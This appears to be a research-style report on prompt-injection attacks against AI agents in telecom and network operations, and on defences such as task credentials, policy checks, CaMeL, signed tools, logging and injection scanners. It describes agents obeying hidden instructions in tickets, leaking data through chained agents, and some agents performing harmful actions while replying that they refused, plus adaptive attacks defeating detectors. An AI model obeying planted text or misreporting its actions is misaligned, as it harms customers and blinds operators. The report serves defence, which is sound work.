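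For every agent, optimised direct attacks were more likely to achieve an account takeover than to extract a password, PIN or other secret. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 61.9 per cent for takeovers and 20 per cent for secrets. Chen and colleagues conclude that current safeguards are usually better at detecting requests for secrets than unauthorised account changes. The result for the customer may be much the same, since an attacker who can get the PIN reset doesn't need the old one.

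### How the test design affects the rates

Every attack in the comparison had already worked on the GPT-5.1 agent. The comparison excludes failed drafts, so the attack success rate is probably higher than an attacker would achieve on a first attempt.

On the other hand, nobody adapted the attacks to the agent under test, as a determined attacker would. Testers at NIST, the American standards institute, found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when they developed new attacks specifically for it. That model is now old, but the low rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 may still be partly because the attacks suited a different model.

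The telecom ASR also combines attacks that need very different levels of access, from planting text to altering a tool or skill. Across all 14 areas of work, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time through skills and 22.2 per cent of the time through content in its surroundings, such as messages and web pages. A stranger who writes a malicious trouble ticket can use only planted content, so an agent's overall ASR may overstate the risk from that ticket.

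Chen and colleagues measured how often agents completed ordinary tasks only in runs without an attack. When an attack succeeded, the agent may have also finished the user's task, as it did in the refund case, or dropped it. The results do not show how often each happened, which is the biggest gap for comparing covert malicious activity with repurposing.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored each attacked run twice, once for whether the planted text influenced the agent's actions and once for whether the agent completed its assigned task. They tested agents that work through a computer's command line, not telecom agents. Using both scores in a telecom simulation would show how often an agent finishes its job despite a successful attack, leaving the operator no obvious reason to investigate.

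### Network operations and supercomputers

The simulation by Shayoni and colleagues is closer to network engineering. Agents without defences chose an unsafe action in 82.5 per cent of attacks. Planted instructions that were openly malicious led to an unsafe action in 67.5 per cent of cases, and more plausible planted text, such as a fake approval, did so in 97.5 per cent.

The figures come from three small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 58.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 96.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Operators can run models of this size on their own computers, which may appeal to those that don't want to send network data to an outside provider. The results give these operators good reason to be careful, but they don't show how a large current model would behave in the same job.

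In this test, the agent also chose only one tool call per run, so choosing an unsafe one left no step for its proper work. It took a useful action in just 16.7 per cent of attacks. A single-step test like this cannot show an agent adding a hidden action to its normal work.

In high-performance computing, the attacks succeeded every time, but only four were involved. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system to detect hijacked agents on shared supercomputers and needed attacks to test it on. They tried:

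- instructions in a file on shared storage;
- instructions in a temporary folder that other users' jobs on the same machine can write to;
- a compromised tool;
- two agents working together, with one leaving protected data where the other can collect it and send it out.

All four attacks took control of the target agent and extracted data, 1,158 bytes in total. The researchers ran them in a controlled set-up in which a given attack always produces the same outcome. The result confirms that the test attacks worked as designed, but it does not estimate how often such attacks would succeed against different models, so it should not be compared with the telecom rates as an ASR of 100 per cent.

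The two-agent attack is the most relevant to telecoms because an operator could have one agent that reads customer records and another that is allowed to contact an outside service. An attacker might use them in the same way, but none of the telecom results above measure how often that would work.

### Results on newer models

Tests outside telecom give a rough idea of whether newer models resist planted instructions better. *INFUSE*, from October 2026, covers 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nguyen and colleagues gave the agents 40 tasks, such as fixing software and deploying systems, and planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, command output and archives. The mean attack success rate (ASR) was 19.6 per cent when a language model judged the runs and 15.4 per cent when fixed checks did. Individual models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent.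 Some of the models are small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the mean is not an estimate for the models an operator would buy today.

General ability explained little of the difference in attack success rate between models. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to have lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.5.

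No model explicitly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs, so agents that resisted an attack mostly did so without an outright refusal. An agent may therefore ignore malicious text in a hundred tickets without alerting the operator that somebody is trying to take it over.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested planted instructions in documents that language models use to write compliance paperwork. The mean attack success rate was 10.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8 per cent for GPT-4o. Three small models, from the same families as those in the network-operations test, had rates between 83.8 and 89.7 per cent.

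Orders to override its instructions never worked on Sonnet 5, and attempts to extract data worked 2 per cent of the time. Attempts to break the document's format worked 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to suppress information 5 per cent. All four rates are below the model's average, so here too some other kind of attack must have worked much more often.

Even a 10.7 per cent success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because text that fails once against a model will probably fail again. But an attacker can vary the text, and filing a ticket takes almost no effort.

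The telecom results also suggest that newer models resist attacks better but are not immune. In OpenAI's software, the indirect ASR fell from 43.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. In OpenClaw, it fell from 42.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 12.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. About one in eight attacks still succeeded against the best agent, even though nobody had tailored them to it.

### Cases on live networks

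No telecom intrusion described so far is known to have involved an attacker taking over an operator's own AI agent. The Amazon Q Developer incident is a closer match, but it happened outside telecoms.

These incidents therefore can't be used to check the simulated rates against a real telecom agent. A lack of disclosed cases would be weak evidence that such agents are safe, because an operator may not know that an attacker has been using one of its agents. An operator that did find out might announce a data breach without explaining the agent's part in it.

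A disclosed case of a captured agent would prove that the attack can work on a live network, but it would not give a success rate. Calculating one also requires counting failed attempts, which is hard because an agent that ignores malicious text without reporting it leaves little record of the attempt.

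## Which defences limit what a compromised agent can do?

About one in eight attacks succeeded against the best agent in the telecom simulation, so operators have to plan for compromised agents. Chen and colleagues found that safeguards in the prompt, such as warnings about suspicious text, made agents like Claude Code and OpenClaw harder to attack, but sophisticated attacks still worked. They conclude that these safeguards are insufficient and call for guardrails outside the model or built-in controls on what the agent can execute, which can work even after an attacker has fooled the model.

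### Safeguards that rely on the model

In the network-operations simulation by Shayoni and colleagues, a prompt telling agents that tickets and logs are untrusted, and that major changes need a verified approval, reduced the rate of unsafe actions from 82.5 to 25.6 per cent. Marking where the untrusted text began and ended reduced it to 18.3 per cent. Asking the same model to judge each proposed action, without showing it the attacker's text, reduced it to 10 per cent. The benefit varied greatly between models. With the added warnings, the rate was 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 63.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

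Every defence in that test faced the same attacks, but a real attacker can revise an attack that fails. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a program that detects injections, with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model. PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks, but 28 per cent of attacks succeeded once an automated attacker could adapt the text. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7 per cent, compared with 41.8 per cent for the most successful adaptive attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which adaptive attackers got past defences, 12 in one study and eight in the other.

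Current models are also vulnerable to a persistent attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66 per cent at the largest query budget.

### A billing ticket and a request for someone's location

Suppose a billing agent is working on a ticket in which a customer, Anna, disputes a roaming charge. Hidden text in the ticket tells the agent to locate another subscriber, Ben. The agent obeys and calls the location tool with Ben's number. This table shows how each layer of defence would respond on its own.

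| Layer | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The agent's key with the register of approved agents | Allows it, because this really is the billing agent |
| Task credential | Ben's number with the number in the token for this ticket | Refuses |
| Policy check before the tool call | The tool and Ben's number with the ticket's type and subscriber | Refuses |
| Plan made before reading the ticket | The call with the planned calls | Refuses, because the plan has no location lookup |
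| Signed tools | The location tool with its approved version | Allows it, because the tool is genuine |
| Network segmentation | The location service's address with those the agent may contact | Refuses, if the address isn't on the list |
| Human approval | The action with a list of high-impact changes | Usually allows it, because a lookup changes nothing |

All of the refusals work even if the software does not recognise the hidden text as malicious. The credential and the policy check both depend on the operator knowing that the ticket is about Anna, so the operator must take that fact from a reliable source, such as her login, and not from the text of the complaint. If an attacker could open a ticket in Ben's name, both checks would compare Ben's number with itself and allow the lookup.

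Anna's own location is a harder case, because a roaming dispute may depend on which country she was in. The operator could give the billing agent a tool that returns only the country she was in on the date of the charge. A compromised agent could still misuse the tool to learn which country she had been in, but not to follow her movements today.

### Identities and credentials for a single task

If each agent has a separate identity, with its own account and key, an operator can give it narrower permissions, trace its actions and shut it off without stopping the others. But the operator then has more accounts to manage, and separate identities alone don't stop an attacker from making an agent do hidden work or redirecting it completely.

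A task credential restricts the agent much more. When the ticketing system assigns Anna's ticket, a separate service issues a token that covers her billing records and lasts for, say, 15 minutes, so a stolen copy soon expires. The agent can't use the token to open other customers' records or change routers, which limits both hidden work and full redirection.

The service must take the token's scope from the ticketing system, because a compromised agent that could set its own scope would request more access. The databases must check the token's scope as well as its validity. Older support systems may recognise only ordinary user accounts, so the operator might have to put an intermediary in front of them.

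Task credentials fail when the attacker's goal is within the task, such as an improper refund to Anna. They are also weaker for fault-finding, because its scope is harder to define. There seem to be no published tests of them on telecom agents, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

### Separate agents for reading and writing

An operator can have one agent read tickets and logs and another make changes. Shah recommends giving agents that investigate faults as few tools as possible. An agent that can only read logs and look up system details can't gain extra privileges or run an attacker's code, even if it follows instructions in hidden text.

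This mainly limits repurposing. The reading agent can still open records for an attacker, and it can leak them if it can also send messages. Separating access to customer data from outside communication would make leaks harder.

The handover between the agents is the weak point. If the reading agent sends its diagnosis as free text, the text may contain hidden instructions. Limiting the diagnosis to fixed fields makes this harder, but the writing agent then gets less information about the fault and may be unable to adapt if the repair doesn't work.

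### Policy checks before every tool call

A policy check sits between the model and its tools, and can refuse any call the model proposes. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built one using Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It works like this:

1. The agent proposes a call, such as a refund.
2. The software gets the relevant facts from the operator's own database, such as who owns the order. It ignores any claims in the text that the agent has read.
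3. It allows the call only if a rule permits it, all the requirements hold and no prohibition applies. If any necessary data is missing, it refuses.
4. It records an approved call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use action while the result is uncertain.

Some actions also need the customer's confirmation. Each confirmation applies to one exact action and works only once, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different refund.

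Sankar and colleagues tested this check in Chen and colleagues' telecom simulation, using five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. Agents still completed about 75 per cent of ordinary tasks.

That result is encouraging, but the test allowed agents only to read, and its ordinary telecom tasks rarely required anything else. Across all seven areas tested, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. A telecom agent that has to correct bills or issue refunds would probably be much less useful under the same policy.

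In another test, with no attacker, agents could make changes for customers of a simulated retailer, airline and telecom company. Without the check, they made at least 33 changes that the policy prohibited. With it, they made none. When the software explained each refusal, task completion fell from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The calls it stopped included 268 involving something the customer didn't own. A similar check would protect Ben's location.

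Policy checks on tools can't stop an agent from causing harm through its reply. In customer service and travel, attacks of this kind still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of protected runs, compared with 41 per cent of unprotected ones. The proofs show only that the software applies its rules correctly, so people still have to write the right rules and supply accurate data.

Filtering a compromised agent's replies can limit what it leaks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that kept adapting. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked replies before users saw them let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Customer data is harder to filter than the secrets planted in advance for this test, because the agent may need to tell one customer her own address while withholding another's.

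Shayoni and colleagues tested a simpler policy check for network changes. It allowed a configuration change only if a trusted record showed a current approval for that exact change, tool and device. With this check, agents took no unsafe actions in 240 attacks, and all 30 approved changes went through. Blocking the configuration tool altogether stopped all 30 approved changes, and agents still took unsafe actions in 5 per cent of attacks. The agents could probably still look up sensitive details of the network's layout.

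The perfect score is unsurprising because none of the attacks had a genuine approval. An attacker who could alter the approval records would get past the check.

### CaMeL and similar designs

Another approach is to prevent untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. The best-known example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides the work:

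1. A planning model sees the trusted instruction and a description of the tools, but no tickets or logs. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a second model reads the text and returns a value, such as the disputed amount. This model cannot call any privileged tools.
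4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and can check security rules before every tool call.

Hidden text can therefore give the program a false value but can't add a new step, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) also explains. In Anna's case, the program might fetch her bill, compare the charge with her tariff and draft a reply. The ticket couldn't add a lookup of Ben's location, but it might still get the agent to refund too much.

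CaMeL also needs a trusted instruction to plan from. In most tests this is the user's request, but a telecom ticket contains the customer's words, and the customer may be the attacker. The operator would have to write a standard instruction for each type of ticket and treat the customer's text only as data.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compared CaMeL with several alternatives on AgentDojo, a test with simulated office, chat, banking and travel tools. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes the policy, plan or constraints that the software then enforces. CapLite, the researchers' own design, derives its rules from the tool descriptions and the user's request. These are averages for 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small:

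| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.7% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.5% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, largely determine the cost. Models often wrote poor rules for themselves, and Progent let attacks through with 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL's usual problem was that the agent didn't complete its task. With one model, 68 per cent of runs produced no usable program.

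CapLite also stopped two types of attack that the researchers designed to defeat it. But it only guarantees that hidden text can't add an action that changes or sends something, or redirect such an action to a target the user didn't name. The text can still influence what the agent reads. For example, the agent might still look up Ben's location, and if the attacker had filed the ticket, the normal reply could send that location to the attacker.

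More capable models lose less usefulness with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system in which one agent delegates work to four others. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect the system, as one demonstration showed. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained hidden instructions to email the information to an outsider. The coordinating and database agents followed their plans, but the coordinator included the poisoned summary in its request to the notification agent, which trusted the whole request and sent the email to the outsider. A telecom agent that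 passes its diagnosis to a repair agent could create the same problem.

The multi-CaMeL defence sends instructions and data separately and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all these attacks even without CaMeL, so they were not a hard test for the newest models.

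Other studies also find a trade-off between security and usefulness. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences against newly generated attacks and found that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent, but agents using it completed only 27.5 per cent of their tasks. PromptArmor, which screens text before the agent reads it, let 7.5 per cent of attacks succeed, but agents using it completed 90 per cent of their tasks. However, filters can perform better in fixed tests than against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* found that some defences, especially those that restrict the system around the model, still gave protection against such attackers.

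*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that use prompts or filters. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a set of 17 computer tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with Fides, another defence. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 33 needed extra computation. Most also couldn't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent has just read. Fault-finding has many such steps, so CaMeL would probably suit routine billing better than fault-finding.

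### Signed tools and network segmentation

A digital signature lets the agent's software check that a tool, prompt or model file is the one the operator approved. This would stop an attacker from quietly changing a tool's description after approval. Signatures are most useful against poisoned tools, which can support either hidden work or full redirection. The operator has to review and sign every update, which takes time.

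A signature doesn't show that the approved version was safe. If a model already had a backdoor when the operator signed it, the signature will still be valid. Signing a tool's description also doesn't stop the supplier's server from returning false results, which it could start doing while the description stays the same.

Network segmentation limits which systems an agent's machine can contact. It could stop a repurposed agent from contacting an attacker's server or reaching core components that don't properly check the messages they receive. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a study of AI agents for security testing, calls network isolation the most fundamental guardrail for them. It recommends keeping the policy where the agent can't change it and having the operating system enforce it. Checking only the text of a tool call isn't enough, because a program the agent starts may do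 something different.

Segmentation is less effective against covert activity. A billing agent needs access to the billing database, and it may still be able to leak data through its connection to the model provider. The restrictions can also block legitimate repairs when engineers forget to list a system the agent needs.

### Limiting the number of changes

An operator can also limit how quickly agents change the network. If an attacker repurposed an agent that can alter 20 cells a minute, the agent could affect 300 cells in 15 minutes.

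Now suppose the operator's software releases changes in batches of five cells. The first batch goes out at minute 0, and the second goes out at minute 10 only if the first passes a health check. The third can't go out until minute 20, so the agent can affect at most ten cells in the first 15 minutes, or five if the check detects a problem with the first batch.

The limit must apply to all agents together. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled 30 separate runs could change 300 cells in 15 minutes. The health check must use measurements that the agent can't alter. Even then, a change that weakens security without affecting service could pass the check.

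This does little against hidden data access, because looking up a record doesn't change any cells. A limit on lookups wouldn't help much either. In the earlier example, an agent made 5,000 legitimate lookups a day, about one every 17 seconds, and a hidden one about every 14 minutes. A limit low enough to stop the hidden lookups would also interfere with the agent's normal work.

Slow batches also delay legitimate changes. A change to 300 cells would need 60 batches, and the last would go out almost ten hours after the first. If the batch size doubled after each successful check, the last would go out after 50 minutes. A compromised agent could then affect 15 cells in the first 15 minutes, still far fewer than 300.

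### Human approval and the loss of speed

Operators may object that these checks remove the speed they bought agents for. Human approval is the most serious problem. If an agent handles 5,000 tickets a day and an engineer spends three minutes approving each one, the approvals take 250 hours of work a day. If only 2 per cent of tickets need approval, that falls to five hours.

*LivePI* (2026) describes a defence that checks each tool call against fixed rules, then allows it, blocks it or sends it for review. Shah proposes, but didn't test, a similar scheme for agents that debug cloud systems, in which reads are approved automatically, changes need human approval and the riskiest commands are banned. A telecom operator could also automatically approve small changes that are easy to reverse, such as restoring one port's settings, and require human approval only for changes across a region. But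 approving all reads automatically would let a compromised agent collect customer data, so the operator still needs to check whose records each read involves.

Requiring engineers to approve the agent's proposals mainly limits repurposing. It fails if they approve proposals without checking them or believe a false diagnosis. Comparing each proposal with independent measurements would help but take longer.

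Some agents must act too quickly for a person to approve each decision. GSMA's *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (2026) notes that telecom agents work under strict timing and safety constraints. An agent that adjusts radio settings every second can't wait for an engineer, but software can keep its changes within limits an engineer set in advance.

Automated policy checks needn't add much delay. In tests on recorded refusals, Sankar and colleagues' software took a median of 2 milliseconds to find a corrected version of a call and prove that the rules allowed it. A language model usually takes much longer to choose an action. Delay is therefore a stronger objection to human approval and CaMeL than to simple checks on tool calls.

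### What the industry recommends

Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks* lists ten practices from guidance that OWASP, a software security organisation, published in December 2025. OWASP recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only the permissions and freedom to act that its tasks require. Ericsson endorses this advice for telecom operators but presents no tests of it.

NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, gives similar advice about identity and narrow permissions. Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, who led the alliance's project, say in Fierce Network's interview *NGMN* that these measures are essential for live networks with several agents, but not necessarily for a trial, particularly one with a single agent.

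GSMA's advice is less developed. Its *Mobile Telecommunications Security Landscape* (2026) discusses agents as an emerging security topic. Its *Agentic AI in Telecom* says a group of GSMA members is still preparing a guide to threats against agents, with templates that operators can reuse.

| Measure | Who recommends it | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | OWASP, Ericsson, NGMN | Read-only access in a telecom simulation |
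| A separate identity for each agent | OWASP, Ericsson, NGMN | Recommendation only |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | OWASP, Ericsson | Checks of approval records in a network simulation, but not engineers' decisions |
| Signed prompts and tool definitions | OWASP, Ericsson | Recommendation only |
| No unnecessary autonomy | OWASP, Ericsson | Recommendation only |
| Keeping an agent's output out of its trusted memory | OWASP, Ericsson | Recommendation only |
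| Shared guide to threats | GSMA | Still in development |

Ericsson's list doesn't include a design like CaMeL, although researchers have tested CaMeL much more thoroughly than most of the measures on the list. One reason may be that CaMeL adds overhead and makes agents less useful. Nobody appears to have tested it on a telecom network.

Ericsson also says the protections in its own service for radio-network rApps include approval for riskier operations, minimal access and records of what agents do. This is a vendor's account of its product, so it doesn't show how well the protections work against an attacker. Reindl and Klas said NGMN doesn't know how many operators have given their agents separate identities.

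## How can a compromised agent be detected and shut down?

Restricting an agent's access limits the damage it can do, but an attacker who controls the agent can still use whatever access the current task requires. To detect this misuse, the operator needs good records and a way to search them. The operator then has to stop the agent without destroying evidence or leaving thousands of tickets unanswered.

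### What to record, and where to keep it

An investigator has to connect each action to the text that prompted it, the ticket it was for and its effect on the network, but no single system holds all of this information.

| What to record | Where the record comes from | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent read, with its source | The software that runs the agent | Hidden instructions in a ticket or log |
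| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | A gateway between the agent and its tools | A lookup that the agent left out of its report |
| Credentials used, and the ticket each belongs to | The token service and the databases | Use of a stolen token from another machine |
| Network settings before and after each task | The routers and base stations | A change that nobody requested |
| Outbound traffic | A firewall or proxy | Contact with an attacker's server |

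The agent's account must not be able to edit or delete these records. A separate machine should receive each entry as soon as it is written, because an attacker who controls the agent's machine could alter anything stored there. The attacker could also send false entries after taking control, so records from databases, routers and firewalls are stronger evidence than the agent software's own log. The operator also has to protect the records, because they will contain customers' data.

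*Closing the Visibility Gap* (Yu, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for open radio networks that makes tampering with records detectable. A small program in the controller of a radio unit records configuration changes and control commands. It calculates a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each record, combines the hashes into one, and signs the result with a key protected by a security chip. If someone later alters a record, the combined hash no longer matches the signed one. Each cycle took about 200 milliseconds. The prototype monitors radio equipment, not AI agents, but an operator could sign an agent's records in the same way.

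An agent's own report is weak evidence of what it did. In the telecom simulation by Chen and colleagues, some agents carried out a harmful action and then wrote a reply refusing to do it. Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't make its report reliable, because the explanation comes from the same model that the attacker may be influencing. Even an uncompromised model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what it did.

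In *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, Ericsson's Ravi Kant Sharma (2026) proposes a checkpoint that looks up the target of each action in the network's data model to determine whether the action reads or changes something. Because the checkpoint ignores the agent's own description of the action, a malicious agent can't pass off a change as a harmless read. The agent's description is still worth keeping, because a mismatch between it and the other records is itself a warning.

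### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose an operator's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 99 per cent of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would raise about 10 real alerts and 10,000 false ones a day, so only about 0.1 per cent of its alerts would be real.

In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate:

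share of alerts that are real = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

This table applies the formula to the same million actions, assuming that an engineer needs three minutes to check each alert.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 5.5 hours |
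| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 1 hour |

Catching every malicious action instead of 99 per cent would barely change these figures. The false-positive rate matters far more.

Requiring two detectors to agree is one way to lower the false alarm rate. If each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless actions and their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same harmless action only 0.01 per cent of the time, and both would still flag 98 per cent of malicious ones. But real mistakes are rarely independent. An unusual but legitimate job, such as repairs after a storm, would probably set off both detectors.

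Published tests can easily hide this problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations of detectors that search records of agents' activity. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples, surely far more than an operator would see in normal work.

They then tested several detectors on simulated office, banking, web, coding and medical agents, and calculated how each would perform if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which means it would score a random hijacked session higher than a random harmless one 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But in 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked, it would raise 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be real. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, 0.4 per cent of its alerts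 would be real.

The share of alerts that were real also depended heavily on the kind of harmless sessions in the test. At the same 2 per cent attack rate, it was 11.7 per cent when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9 per cent when all of them were chosen to look suspicious. An operator whose agents often do unusual work should expect a share closer to 3.9 per cent.

### What each method can notice

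The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each method works and on the tests described below, none of which used traffic from a live telecom network.

| Method | Covert malicious activity | Repurposing | Main blind spot | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the agent's inputs | Moderate | Moderate | Attacks that use no suspicious text | Simulations, mostly outside telecoms |
| Comparing behaviour with a baseline | Low if the extra activity is small | High | Attacks that resemble normal work | Simulations outside telecoms; a telecom design |
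| Matching actions to the assigned task | High for unrelated records | High | Misuse of data that the task requires | Simulations outside telecoms; a network-operations simulation |
| Comparing reported with actual network state | High for hidden changes, none for reading data | High for changes | Harmful changes that the agent reports accurately | Radio prototype; reasoning |
| Decoy subscriber records | High for bulk copying | High for bulk copying | Attackers who choose their victims | Reasoning |
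| Analysing outbound traffic | Low for small leaks | Moderate | Leaks through approved services | Reasoning |

### Scanning what the agent reads

An input scanner is a small model that checks each ticket, log or tool result for hidden instructions before the agent reads it. It works the same way against hidden work for attackers and full redirection, because the agent has not yet acted on the input.

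The largest recent comparison shows how much scanners differ. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 of them on material from AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo is the simulation used to compare CaMeL with other defences, and τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without an AI model, so the tool outputs were certain to be harmless, then repeated this with attacks planted in the data. A third test, BIPIA, used emails, tables and programming answers.

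These are the results for six of the scanners. The detection rates are for a threshold that allows 1 per cent false positives, while the false-positive rates are for each scanner's default settings.

| Scanner | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
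| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The scanner PIGuard was excellent on BIPIA but almost useless on AgentDojo. Its training data included more than 1,000 complete BIPIA inputs, and Liu concludes that scanners work on text in the same form as their training data. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent simulations after training on agent-style inputs that shared no data with any of the tests. Operators should therefore test a scanner on their own tickets and logs before choosing it, because a public score may be a poor guide to how well it works on them.

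False alarms can disrupt a large share of tasks because one task involves several tool results, any of which may be flagged. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1 per cent of harmless results, which would have interrupted 69.1 per cent of tasks. PIGuard classified the harmless message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence.

Changing the threshold doesn't always help. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested scanners on harmless text that resembles an attack. Two models trained to detect injections wrongly flagged 38 and 47 per cent of it, with confidence above 90 per cent in about a third of those mistakes. A telecom runbook full of commands could trigger the same false alarms.

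Scanners also miss attacks that contain no instructions. Prompt Guard 2 caught most of the AgentDojo attacks but none of the attacks that Pasquini and colleagues hid in telemetry, probably because that text looked like an ordinary log and gave the agent false evidence. A stolen credential or a backdoored model may involve no suspicious input. Attackers have also bypassed some detectors by adapting to them. Liu's tests used only fixed attacks, so the detection rates are upper limits.

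### Comparing behaviour with a baseline

A behaviour baseline describes what an agent normally does, such as which tools it calls, in what order and how often. Repurposing should stand out against this baseline, for example when an agent that usually changes one port per ticket suddenly changes 300 sites. A smaller change, such as a two per cent rise in customer lookups, is harder to spot.

*TraceAegis* (2025) builds its baseline from the order of an agent's tool calls and whether they make sense together. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reports that TraceAegis achieved an F1 score above 0.94, where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms. But about half of the test samples were anomalous, so the score doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise when attacks are rare. TraceAegis also needs labelled examples for each kind of work.

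Zavrak's tests show that a baseline needs to include what the agent read and wrote. A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a crude fingerprint of each call's arguments had an AUROC of 0.64. Detectors given the content of the calls scored between 0.89 and 0.975. This makes sense for covert activity, since a hidden lookup can use the same tool as a legitimate one and differ only in the customer's number.

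Some harmless sequences of actions can also look like theft. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examined a detector that flagged agents for recalling something from memory and then sending a message. It also flagged agents that looked up a project deadline and emailed it to their own team. Only the recipient's address distinguished this from theft, and the detector didn't use it. Some models were far more likely than others to recall information before sending a message, so an operator that changes its agent's model may also have to rebuild the baseline.

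A baseline learned from one set of data may not work on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on synthetic records from one benchmark, but the detectors did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Many had learned quirks of the synthetic records. For example, the number "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of harmless training sessions but only 5 per cent of attacked ones.

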